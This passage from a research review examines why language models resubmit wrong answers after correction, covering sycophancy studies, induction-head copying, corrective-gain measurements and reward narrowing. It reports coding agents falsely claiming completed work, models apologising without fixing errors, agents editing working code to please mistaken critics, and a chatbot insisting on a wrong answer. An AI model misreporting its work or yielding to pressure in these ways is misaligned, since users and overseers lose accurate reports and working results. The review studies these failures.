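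The judge did much better when the error was the only difference between two answers, preferring the original to its corrupted copy in at least 96% of cases for every type of error. Comparisons are harder when the rest of the text changes too, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge favoured changes of style. Human annotators also found these comparisons very hard, because the answers were long and covered so many subjects.

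The judge in that experiment was not used to train a model, but language models often judge replies for training. GPT-4.1 helped choose the preferred replies in the other half of OLMo 3's data. If such a judge rewards a retry that reads better but still contains the error, training will reinforce improving the wording without fixing the error. In code and mathematics, developers can use tests or known answers instead, so if this explanation is right, models should be less likely to accept a correction there without acting on it.

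### Apologies followed by the same answer

The available measurements don't fit that prediction very well. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compares how often models acknowledged a correction with how often they revised their work:

| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Acknowledged but not revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | 0% to 5.7% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | 3.1% to 6.7% |
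| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | 7.1% to 13.6% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that both cover the same replies. In coding, 13.6% of replies made no revision, so at most 13.6% acknowledged the correction without acting on it. At least 7.1% did so, because the share of replies that acknowledged the correction was 7.1 percentage points higher than the share that revised. Models therefore do sometimes acknowledge a correction without acting on it, but this is fairly uncommon here. It is most common in coding, where checking should be easiest. In writing, models often revised their work without acknowledging the correction.

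Coding agents also act on most corrections to their reasoning. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), researchers replayed failed runs and corrected a false claim the agent had made. In runs with several such claims, 91 of 102 corrections fixed the linked defect. Across the study, 20 replays lacked the targeted fix. The agent left the faulty code untouched in about half of them, and in three, all by DeepSeek-V3.2, it resubmitted the original patch.

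A model can claim to have fixed an error without fixing it, just as it can apologise without changing its answer. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and that all its citations resolved. In the feedback one round earlier, both test cases had scored 5 with no matching citations. All nine of the unsupported final reports in the building and optimisation tasks claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

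Such claims take up users' time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) reports that dealing with one took a median of three user messages and about five and a half minutes of the agent's time, and that a tenth of cases took nine messages or more. In a column for Mint, Mala Bhargava describes a friend whose chatbot spent a day apologising without ever producing a transcript, which another chatbot produced in five minutes.

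None of these studies establishes all four facts: that the first answer was wrong, that the correction was sound, that the reply accepted it, and that the answer stayed the same. They also don't compare models before and after preference training. The argument that this training encourages easy apologies is therefore still a hypothesis. Copying from the conversation or a narrow range of likely answers could equally explain why a model apologizes but repeats its old answer.

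### Five models and three ways of asking

The effect of a challenge on the answer itself is better documented. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) borrow the concept of repair from the study of human conversation, where it means how people deal with misunderstandings and mistakes. They gave five models 2,511 solvable mathematics questions and 2,600 unsolvable ones, such as problems with missing information. The right response to an unsolvable question was to decline to give a number.

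After each answer, right or wrong, they tried three follow-ups in separate conversations. The first was "Are you sure?" The second asked whether the model was sure its specific answer was correct. The third was "Shouldn't it be 36?", though 36 was never the right answer. The ranges below cover all three follow-ups on the solvable questions.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
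|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | about 5% to 10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% to 100% | about 5% to 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12% to 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 57% to 69% | 62% to 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% to 92% | up to 62% |

GPT-4o resubmitted its wrong answer 72% to 73% of the time, Phi-4 75% to 82% and Claude 57% to 59%. The remaining retries gave a new wrong answer. The follow-up influenced Mistral most. When the follow-up suggested 36, Mistral replaced 79% of its wrong answers with other wrong ones.

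The rates for wrong answers come from few questions, because most models got nearly all the solvable ones right. Claude missed only about 50. The figures for DeepSeek and Mistral also conflict with the paper's appendix, which puts their average accuracy after the follow-ups at 37% and 40%. That is too low for models that kept as many right answers as the table shows.

Models made far more mistakes on the unsolvable questions, so those rates are less noisy. GPT-4o kept 73% to 77% of its wrong answers and Phi-4 77% to 92%, compared with 43% to 48% for Claude and 44% to 51% for DeepSeek. In its first answers to these questions, before any challenge, Claude mentioned a problem with the question in an estimated 70% of the cases where it wrongly gave an answer anyway. That estimate comes from a simple classifier that was right about 75% of the time.

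Lachenmaier and colleagues' results are good evidence that models differ in how readily they change an answer. They are weaker evidence about how models respond to a clear correction, because "Are you sure?" expresses doubt without saying that the answer is wrong, and the study did not count apologies.

### Giving up right answers and refusing openly

If a tendency to please determined models' answers as well as their wording, we would expect them to give in when a user objects. How often they do varies widely by model. In a University of Arizona study reported by Digital Trends, researchers repeated 100 false statements to seven models up to 50 times in the same conversation. GPT-3.5 affirmed them in 12.3% of interactions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in under 1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the statements at first but accepted 18 by the end.

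Argument had a different effect from repetition. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2% when the researchers argued with it, though its frequent sarcasm made some replies hard to classify. Most of the other models resisted argument fairly well. All seven models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Newer systems can still give in to criticism, especially in their actions. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that standard coding agents edited source files after more than half of mistaken complaints, sometimes breaking code that worked. They did this even when they didn't explicitly agree with the critic, which is the reverse of accepting a correction without acting on it.

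Models can also keep a wrong answer without trying to please the user. In September 2026, a user known as Husk asked ChatGPT's Voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". It said three, but there are four. Landymore (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that it spelled out the word and repeated "three" each time Husk objected. At one point it replied "Alright", which sounded like a concession, but when Husk asked whether it agreed, it said no.

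Voice claimed to be running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee later said it used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to stronger models but had not done so here. The video shows that a model can resubmit an answer many times while openly rejecting the correction, which a tendency to please does not explain. One video of a voice product can't show how often this happens.

### Whether resubmission and capitulation share a cause

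In the mathematics study, the models that kept nearly all their right answers also corrected few of their wrong ones, while DeepSeek changed both kinds freely. This is further evidence that a general readiness to change an answer affects both failures. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, give a formula that helps to show what would follow. If a model abandons a right answer with probability a at each challenge, and corrects a wrong one with probability c, its accuracy after many challenges approaches:

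long-run accuracy = c / (a + c)

Doubling both a and c leaves the result unchanged, so a model that is only more willing to change its answers reaches the same accuracy sooner. It has to get better at telling which answers need changing to end up more accurate.

*Thinking-in-Bets* provides some evidence from coding that a rule that only makes a model firmer can reduce capitulation but increase resubmission, and that this tradeoff is avoidable. When rules told Google's 3.5 Flash to stand firm, it left its code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports. When the agent instead recorded which claims it had tested before reading the user's reply, it attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports, and unnecessary edits fell by 38% to 60% across the models tested. A model's readiness to change its answer also can't be the only cause of resubmission, because Claude and GPT-4o kept their right answers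 about equally often but differed in how many wrong ones they kept.

### Telling pleasing from repetition

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the user's tone while keeping the correction the same. The researchers would collect wrong answers and write one sound correction for each, such as "March has 31 days." They would deliver each correction in a friendly, neutral or angry message, or as output from a program. For each retry, they would record separately whether the reply contains an acceptance of the correction and whether the answer stays the same.

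An experiment by He and colleagues offers a partial template for testing the effect of tone. They compared "Think again", "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong" over nine turns, and "You are wrong" usually reduced accuracy the most. Repeating the question without any challenge, as a control, changed accuracy by less than 3 points. But "You are wrong" and "Think again" differ in content as well as tone, so the results can't isolate the effect of tone.

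Tone might change only the apology, which would fit both explanations. The experiment therefore also needs a condition in which the model may reason as usual but must not comment on the correction. If the apology takes the place of a fix, forbidding it should produce more fixes. Running the whole test on OLMo 3 before and after its preference training would show whether that training makes the model more likely to accept a correction without changing its answer.

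| Comparison | If pleasing causes the resubmission | If the model merely repeats itself |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly, neutral or angry user | The rate of resubmission varies with tone | It stays the same |
| Person or program | The rate differs | It stays the same |
| Comments allowed or forbidden | More fixes when forbidden | No difference |
| Before or after preference training | More resubmissions after | About as many before |

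Models whose first answers were right should also receive the same messages, but with mistaken corrections in place of sound ones. If both failures depend on how readily a model changes its answer, a tone that makes models abandon right answers more often should also make them resubmit wrong ones less often. The questions would have to be hard enough to produce many wrong answers. Detecting a difference between resubmission rates of 50% and 60% takes nearly 400 wrong answers per condition if each condition uses different questions, and GPT-4o missed only about 75 of the solvable questions in the mathematics study.

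## How a recorded failure makes its own repetition more likely

On a retry, a language model may copy its failed answer, which is usually still in the context. This could happen even when there is nobody to please.

### Copying from context

Much of this copying seems to depend on attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the process with the sequence A B C A B, where C comes next if the pattern continues. In a small two-layer model, a head in the first layer adds information about each token to the token after it, so the information stored at C includes the B before it. At the latest B, a head in the second layer, called an induction head, uses this information to find the C that followed the earlier B and makes C more probable as the next token.

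Copying earlier text is normally useful. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text about Michael Jordan, where copying lets a model complete "Michael" with "Jordan" and not "Jackson". But copying works the same way when the earlier text is a wrong answer. If the conversation contains "The answer is 28" and the model begins its retry with "The answer is", copying favours 28. A corrected tool call often begins exactly like the failed one, so copying favours the old text at the point where the new call should differ.

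The evidence for this mechanism is good in small models. Disabling the induction heads damages a model's ability to learn from its context, and the heads appear abruptly during training, just as that ability improves. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, where most of the evidence comes from observing their behaviour rather than tracing the circuit. Copying also doesn't seem to be confined to a few heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment that removed heads one by one, starting with those that copied least. The model's total capacity for copying fell almost linearly from the first removal.

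*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers recent work on excessive copying. Researchers in 2025 found neurons that amplify the signal from induction heads. Others argued that these heads can dominate the output so strongly that they suppress other heads' contributions, leaving the model almost certain to continue the pattern. A third group found two separate mechanisms behind repetition, one of them a circuit that develops late in training and copies with high confidence.

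Researchers still disagree about the root cause of repetition. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on repetitive training text with those based on copying circuits. Both could be right, since the amount of repetition in the training text affects whether a model forms induction heads, which are copying circuits.

An older experiment shows that repetition in a model's input makes further repetition more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia text. They took 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia and from books, plus 1,000 strings of random tokens, and fed each one to the model 100 times in a row. After one earlier copy, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than on their first appearance. Their probabilities rose with further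 copies until they reached a ceiling. The rise was faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, but it occurred even for the random strings.

In that experiment, the model received no signal that repeating the sentence was a mistake. A model retrying after corrective feedback does receive one, which may or may not outweigh its tendency to copy.

### Corrective gain

Gumaan tested this on small models with a measure called corrective gain:

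G = log P(failed action | context before the attempt) − log P(failed action | context + attempt + error message)

A positive gain means that the record of the failure made the action less likely, as a developer would want. Suppose the log-probability of a call is −20 before the failure and −3 after it. The gain is −20 − (−3) = −17 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The probability of writing that exact call has risen from about two in a billion to about 5%.

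Gumaan constructed the failing actions so that every model would face the same ones. In the simulated office, these were correct calls with small alterations, such as find_contacts in place of find_contact or a date in the wrong format. The second environment, program repair, used short Python functions from a public set called MBPP, each with one edit that made it fail its tests. The error output came from Python itself. In these experiments, Gumaan only calculated how probable each fixed string was and did not have the models generate any text.

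Six models took part in the tool-calling experiment:

| Model | Gain (nats) | Gain per token | Repeat probability, before → after | Greedy repeats after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | −1.21 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | −0.93 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | −0.94 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | −1.47 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | −0.92 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
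| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | −0.71 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

The gain was negative for every model and on at least 90% of the test items. It averaged −17.4 nats, or −1.03 nats per token. Gumaan describes this as a factor of 2.8 in the odds of each token, since e^1.03 is about 2.8. Strictly, 2.8 is a ratio of probabilities, which approximates a ratio of odds only when the probabilities are small. The factor multiplies across the tokens in a call.

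Results for program repair were similar. The average gain for the three smallest models was −73.6 nats, larger in magnitude than for tool calls mostly because programs have many more tokens. The gain per token was again about −1 nat.

The repeat probability in the table covers only four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. On average, the failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The model could also write something else, so this share is not the chance that it would repeat the call.

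Greedy decoding comes closer to what an agent would do. Before the failure, it never produced the failed call. Afterwards, it reproduced the call token for token on 19% of items on average, but almost all of these repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B had the second most negative gain but no greedy repeats. A string can become millions of times more probable and still be less probable than another if it was improbable enough at the start.

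### Separating the call from the error message

A failure record contains the text of the failed action and an error message. To measure their effects separately, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, "Call recorded." The copying term is the change in the action's log-probability from before the attempt to after this neutral record. The meaning term is the further change when the error message replaces the acknowledgement. The two terms sum to −G.

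In the earlier example, suppose the call's log-probability rises from −20 to −5 after the neutral record and to −3 after the error message. The copying term is +15 and the meaning term is +2, so copying accounts for 15 nats of the 17-nat increase. If the model had used the error message to avoid repeating the call, the meaning term would be negative enough to outweigh the copying term.

On the tool calls, the copying term averaged 14.5 nats, or 83% of the total. The meaning term averaged 2.8 nats, so being told about the error made these models slightly more likely to repeat the call. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message often names the tool and the argument again. In program repair, the meaning term could be negative. For SmolLM2-360M it was −0.7 nats, so the Python error slightly discouraged repetition, but the copying term was 71 nats.

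The error message is also longer than "Call recorded.", so Gumaan padded the neutral message to the same length. The meaning term fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 nats, and the copying term remained far larger.

Another version of the test used a message that the call had succeeded. Only the smallest model was less likely to repeat the call after the failure message than after the success message. The other five were more likely to repeat it after the failure message, though for two of them the difference could easily be noise. This is weaker evidence that the models ignored the verdict than it looks, because an agent should move on to the next step after a success, so the success message is also a reason not to repeat the call. The neutral message is a better baseline.

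The copying term shows the effect of having the text of the call present. Induction heads are a plausible explanation for this effect, but Gumaan did not look inside the models or test whether disabling those heads would remove it.

### Changing one part of the record

If the text of the call causes most of the effect, changing the error message should matter less than changing the number of copies. Gumaan tested this on two of the models. The table gives the change in the failed call's log-probability compared with the standard record, so positive numbers mean repetition became more likely.

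| Change to the record | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Longer error message with a hint | −0.09 | −0.31 |
| Error message quotes the failed call | +1.31 | +0.10 |
| Failure placed before the successful steps | −0.94 | −0.82 |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.06 | +3.61 |
| Same call fails three times | +3.29 | +4.78 |
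| A different wrong call fails instead | −15.71 | −11.71 |
| Description of the failure replaces the call | −21.68 | −11.05 |
| Bare note of a failure replaces the call | −24.23 | −13.01 |

The length of the error message made no clear difference in either model, even though the longer version showed the tool's expected arguments and a hint for fixing the call. These figures cover only the failed call, so a good hint could still help by making the correct call more probable.

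Quoting the failed call in the error message adds a second copy of it. This clearly made repetition more likely in SmolLM2-135M, but the effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B was too small to distinguish from zero. Gumaan's average of +0.71 doesn't show this difference. A second failure of the same call had a clear effect in both models, and a third added less. Xu and colleagues saw a similar levelling off with repeated sentences, although in Gumaan's test, unlike theirs, an error message followed every copy.

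Recording a different call's failure instead, as a control, removed about two thirds of the effect in SmolLM2-135M and five sixths in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Most of the effect therefore depends on which call failed, and is not a general tendency for any failure in the context to make any plausible call more likely. The remainder may also be copying, since the substitute was another altered version of the same correct call and shared most of its text.

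The last two rows fit the copying explanation best. When a harness wrote only that the first attempt had failed, without the call or any diagnosis, the effect nearly disappeared in both models. A short description of the error reduced the effect about as much. Across all six models, such a description removed about three quarters of the negative gain. Gumaan writes that it also reduced greedy repeats to zero for every model, but the preprint's table shows 2% for SmolLM2-360M.

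The failed call became more likely by 17.4 nats and the correct call by 4.3 on average, so the balance between them shifted by about 13 nats towards the failed call. This shift affects what the agent is likely to do next, even if copying makes every similar string more probable. If all candidates had risen equally, the repeat probability would have stayed the same and greedy decoding could not have switched to the failed call.

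The effect varied a good deal with the type of error. It was largest when the altered call tried to write to a protected file, between 30 and 52 nats in the five models tested on this error. It was smallest when an argument had the wrong type, at 0.7 nats for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 18.9 for SmolLM2-135M. Differences in length may explain some of this. But copying can also raise the probability of a string more when the string was unlikely to begin with. A model would hardly ever write the protected file's path unprompted, whereas an argument can have the wrong type just because its brackets are missing.

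### Mistakes the model would make anyway

This makes the result harder to apply to ordinary retries. There, the agent generated the failed call itself, so the call was probably already quite likely before it failed. Gumaan's altered calls were mostly unlikely, and greedy decoding never produced them before the failure.

Gumaan's games study tested this in Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, using the original six models plus Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. With constructed mistakes, the average gain was again negative, at −1.38 nats per token, but only four of the eight models showed a clear effect. Llama-3.2-1B's gain was positive, although it had been negative on tool calls. The effect was clear for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost the game.

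When the failed moves came from among each model's own top three choices, the sign reversed. The gain averaged +1.34 nats per token, meaning that the record made those moves less likely. An analysis of all the moves by their initial probability explains the reversal:

| Failed move | Greedy repeats before the record | After the standard record | After a description without the move |
|---|---|---|---|
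| Probability below 1% beforehand | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Probability above 30% beforehand | 91% | 38% | 60% |
| Taken from the model's own top three | 66% | 32% | 36% |

Once a move was in the transcript, its probability depended only weakly on how likely it had been before. Unlikely moves became more likely, and likely moves became less likely. A neutral "Move received." had nearly the same effect as a failure message, so again having the move in the text mattered more than the verdict. Gumaan did not plan this analysis in advance. Any change to the context might weaken the link with the earlier probability somewhat, but describing the failure without the move weakened it much less than including the move did.

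This pattern differs from that of Xu and colleagues, who found that the sentences that were most likely at the start gained most from repetition. Their model was continuing a text, while Gumaan's models were replying to a referee who showed the board again and asked for a move. The set-ups differ in too many other ways to tell which difference matters.

The second and third rows apply to an ordinary retry. Recording the failure helped compared with asking again from the original context, but greedy decoding still chose the rejected move about a third of the time. The claim that recording a failure makes repetition more likely holds best for mistakes the model would not have made itself, such as a wrong answer pasted in by a user or written by another model.

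Gumaan did not repeat this analysis on tool calls, so it is unclear how far it applies to them. When Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own calls with the standard record, 31% of its failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failure. That figure alone doesn't show whether the record raised or lowered the rate of repetition.

The games study also provides evidence on whether a model needs a tendency to please in order to repeat a failed move. Gumaan tested successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B, a public model, on constructed mistakes. The base model, which had no assistant training, had a gain of −0.52 nats per token. After preference training, the gain was −0.12, too close to zero to be sure of an effect. So this model tended to copy failed moves before any training on people's preferences, and that training reduced the tendency. A larger model, or one with different preference training, might behave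 differently.

### Evidence from larger models

The models in both of Gumaan's studies have at most 1.7 billion parameters. The tool-calling study ran on a laptop, and the 7-billion-parameter models planned for the games study did not fit on the free hardware available. Gumaan is the sole author of both preprints. In the second, a different machine reproduced the original gain of −23.92 nats for SmolLM2-135M, which is a useful check on the calculation but not an independent replication.

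Some evidence suggests that the effect weakens as models get larger. In the SmolLM2 family, the gain per token went from −1.21 at 135 million parameters to −0.93 at 360 million and −0.71 at 1.7 billion. The copying term shrank, while the meaning term barely changed. Gumaan writes that the effect shrinks with size in every family tested, but SmolLM2 is the only family in the tool-calling study with more than one size.

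A line fitted through all six models would reach a gain of zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan reports this estimate but rejects it. Leaving out one model at a time moves it anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, far beyond the size of any model tested.

No one else appears to have published a measurement of corrective gain in a larger model, though several studies show that wrong answers in the context affect larger models.

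Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave seven open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters science questions with four options. The conversation already contained a randomly chosen wrong option as the model's own earlier answer, and the user simply asked the question again. The researchers counted how many of the model's wrong answers matched the planted one. If wrong answers were spread evenly, a third would match. In every model, the share rose with the number of planted turns, from 45–87% across models with two turns to 75–99% with ten.

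Larger commercial models copied too. When five earlier turns contained the same correct program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only one version in all 50 samples for three of five coding problems. Without those turns, it wrote between 3 and 27 versions for each of the three. GPT-4.1's programs also became less varied on most of the problems, though usually by a smaller amount. So current models can copy an earlier answer even when it is correct.

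But Nam and colleagues never told the models that an answer was wrong. Asking the same question again without objecting may imply that the user accepted the earlier answer, so their results only show copying of answers that no one had rejected.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to Gumaan's question in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution, told them to check it, and compared their accuracy with that of a fresh attempt. On ten hard problems from the 2024 AIME, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%. Qwen3-8B fell from 56% to 31%, and the larger Qwen3-32B fell almost as far, from 65% to 41%. GPT-5 went from 89% to 88%, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%. On 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each lost about 4 to 6 points, a small drop for so few problems.

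In another test, the researchers labeled the solution as wrong in the prompt and warned the models against copying it, but accuracy still fell substantially on most of the benchmarks. They also used the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, because each answer can be represented as a tree of operations. This let them measure how similar two answers were by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Even when the wrong solution was labeled as wrong, the models' answers were closer to it than the answers they gave without seeing it. The models were reusing the structure of the failed reasoning, which a count of exact repeats would miss.

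Recognising the mistake did not always restore a model's accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at replies in which a model had correctly concluded that the earlier solution was wrong, the two OpenReasoning-Nemotron models recovered to about their normal accuracy or better, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than on a fresh attempt.

The planted solutions in these tests did not necessarily come from the model that had to retry, so, as in Gumaan's first study, some of the effect may come from mistakes the model would not have made itself. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues fed GPT-OSS-20B its own previous answers. Its accuracy declined over successive rounds, while taking a majority vote over independent answers improved accuracy.

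*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a related problem in long, multi-turn tasks: models were less accurate in later turns when the history contained more errors. Among models without extended thinking, larger ones were no less affected. The study measured whether models made further mistakes, which could differ from the earlier ones.

Extending Gumaan's measurement to larger models would take fairly little compute. It requires access to each model's token probabilities and a few hundred calculations per model, but no agent runs. Testing both constructed mistakes and the model's own would show whether a larger model still copies a failed call, and whether the error message starts to outweigh the tendency to copy.

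## Repeated sampling and rewards that narrow the answers

A model can give the same wrong answer twice without copying it from the conversation. If it assigns most of its probability to one answer, it will probably produce that answer again even in a fresh attempt. Reinforcement learning can make this more likely by reducing how much the model's answers vary.

### What independent attempts gain

Pass@K, the score for independent attempts, has a simple form for a single task. If the model solves the task with probability p each time, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so:

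Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A benchmark's score is the average of this probability over its tasks, and it can be much lower than the formula gives for the average p. If a model solves half of the tasks 80% of the time and never solves the rest, its average p is 40%. Its Pass@5 is only about 50%, not the 92% of the earlier example, because more attempts don't help with tasks it can't solve.

Coding agents seem closer to the second case. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each made eight independent attempts at chains of 20 coding requests. The models completed 39% to 67% of the chains in an average attempt, and 60% to 84% at least once in eight attempts. If all chains had been equally hard, even a model that averaged 39% would have completed 98% of them at least once.

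Repeated sampling still helped, raising the share of chains completed by 12 to 30 percentage points over the first attempt alone. But of the 44 chains that no model completed on its first attempt, 19 were still unfinished after ten models had made eight attempts each, or 80 attempts per chain. The models also tended to fail on the same chains. Any two of them agreed on pass or fail for 63% to 90% of chains, compared with 46% to 54% by chance, so the difficulty comes largely from the tasks.

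A record of passes and failures doesn't show whether a model failed in the same way each time. This matters because K samples are usually less likely to include a right answer than K different answers are. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, another wrong answer 5% of the time and the right answer 5% of the time. Five independent attempts would include the right answer only 23% of the time, while three different answers would always include it.

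### Collision probability

The chance that two independent attempts give the same answer is called the collision probability. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, both attempts give y with probability q(y)², so:

collision probability = Σ q(y)²

For the model in the last example, this is 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815. The table compares that model with one that spreads its probability over four answers.

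| Answer probabilities | Two attempts agree | Five attempts all agree | Different answers in five attempts, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.815 | about 59% | 1.5 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.30 | about 1% | 2.8 |

The first model would often look completely stuck to someone who ran it five times, though nothing connects the five attempts.

Liu and colleagues use the collision probability to explain why trained models repeat their mistakes. They relate it to the entropy of the answers, H, calculated in the same way as the semantic entropy described earlier:

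collision probability ≥ e^(−H)

To prove the bound, we start with the collision probability, which is the average value of q(y) when y is drawn from q. The logarithm of this average is at least the average of log q(y), which is −H. With natural logarithms, the collision probability is therefore at least e^(−H). The narrow model in the table has an entropy of 0.39, so its collision probability must be at least 0.67. The other model has an entropy of 1.28, which gives a minimum of 0.28, close to its actual 0.30. The collision probability equals the minimum when all the answers are equally likely.

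Low entropy therefore guarantees frequent repeats, but high entropy doesn't rule them out. If a model gives one answer half the time and spreads the other half evenly over 1,000 answers, its entropy is 4.1 and the bound is below 0.02, yet two attempts agree a quarter of the time. An appendix to the paper presents an exact formula as a tighter version of the bound, but the formula can't be right in general because it reduces to one divided by the number of possible answers, whatever their probabilities.

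These formulas also apply only if q stays the same from one attempt to the next. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume this, since their model draws every answer from a fixed distribution and learns nothing from earlier turns. That assumption fits separate attempts at the same prompt, but not a retry whose context contains the failed answer and a message rejecting it.

### Retries that see earlier failures

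For a retry, the two probabilities in each term can differ:

P(retry repeats first answer) = Σ q(y) × q(y | y already tried and rejected)

If the history has no effect, the probability that the model repeats its answer equals the collision probability. Copying from the context raises the probability of a repeat, and using the feedback lowers it.

Corrective feedback should follow only wrong answers, so a fair baseline leaves out cases where the first answer was right. In the narrow example, a model that ignored the history would resubmit its first wrong answer in (0.9² + 0.05²) / 0.95, or about 86%, of retries. A measured rate of 86% would therefore be no evidence of copying. A rate of 50% would mean the model was making good use of the feedback.

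Liu and colleagues point out that the best possible model that sees its earlier attempts must do at least as well as the best one that doesn't, since it could ignore them. A model that never repeated a rejected answer would do much better. In the narrow example, ruling out the most common wrong answer raises the chance of the right one from 5% to 50% (0.05 / 0.10).

But that argument concerns the best possible model, and an actual model can do worse with the history than without it. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, builds this into a model of agents that call tools. A task has T steps, and each step fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt. After a failure, the failed attempt stays in the context and raises the error rate to ε₁ on later attempts. Yang calls this context contamination. If an attempt succeeds only when every step does, it follows that:

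P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − s₀)(1 − s₁)^(K − 1), where s₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and s₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the error rate per step rises from 5% on the first attempt to 10% on later ones. The first attempt succeeds 60% of the time and each later one 35% of the time. Three attempts then solve the task 83% of the time, whereas three independent attempts with a 5% error rate would solve it 94% of the time.

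At least in the coding chains of *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, a constant error rate per step is a reasonable approximation for a first attempt. Assuming that each model has a fixed chance, about 3% to 6%, of failing for the first time at each request predicts the share of chains without any failure to within three percentage points.

The evidence for the higher rate on retries is harder to interpret. Yang tested the model on data from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. If attempts were independent, Pass@3 would have been 98.6%, which is 17.4 points above the actual result. If one success rate applied to every task and contamination explained the whole gap, success would have to fall sharply, from about 76% on the first attempt to about 12% on each later one.

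Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce such a gap without any contamination. In the coding chains, the eight attempts were independent, yet applying each model's average success rate to every chain would still overestimate its success within eight attempts by at least 14 points. Measuring contamination separately requires comparing retries made with the failure in context to fresh attempts at the same tasks.

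Yang's model also assumes that ε₁ is higher than ε₀, but useful feedback could make ε₁ lower. Both happen in practice. Cheng and colleagues found that several reasoning models were less accurate when shown a wrong solution. In coding tests by Yen and colleagues, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when it saw its failed programs and was told only that they had failed than when it made independent attempts.

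The variety of a model's fresh answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will use feedback. Consistent with this, Yen and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08) between gains from more samples and gains from feedback. Total scores with and without feedback correlated at +0.68, but both include the first attempt, which is made under nearly the same conditions. On the domain-knowledge tasks, no model solved more than about 14% in five independent attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 50% with rubric-based critiques.

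A narrow range of answers should matter most when the feedback is only "try again". The model then has to use its own knowledge to find a different answer, and it may assign nearly all of its probability to the one that failed.

### Why rewards for single answers favour one answer

Reinforcement learning for mathematics and code usually rewards one answer per problem, which encourages a model to stop varying its answers.

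Suppose a question has four plausible answers, whose chances of being right are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A model could give the most likely answer every time, draw one at random in proportion to these chances, or try the answers in order from most to least likely.

| Strategy | Right on the first attempt | Right within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely answer | 40% | 40% |
| Independent random draws | 30% | 73% |
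| A different answer each time | 40% | 100% |

The 30% is the collision probability again, because a random draw succeeds only if it matches the right answer. If training rewards only the first attempt, the model gains ten points by always choosing its most probable answer instead of drawing at random. It gains nothing by learning to try the next answer on its list, because the exercise ends before a second attempt. This training therefore rewards narrowing the distribution but not learning what to do when the most probable answer is wrong.

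The same pressure can affect questions outside the training set. If the answer a model gives most often to a question is usually right, a general tendency to choose that answer will earn more reward. On questions where that answer is wrong, the tendency makes the model repeat the same mistake.

### Fewer distinct answers after training

To see whether this happens, Liu and colleagues compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. They measured the share of answers that were effective, meaning the model had not given them before. The first column lists the training algorithms, which differ in how they use rewards to update the model.

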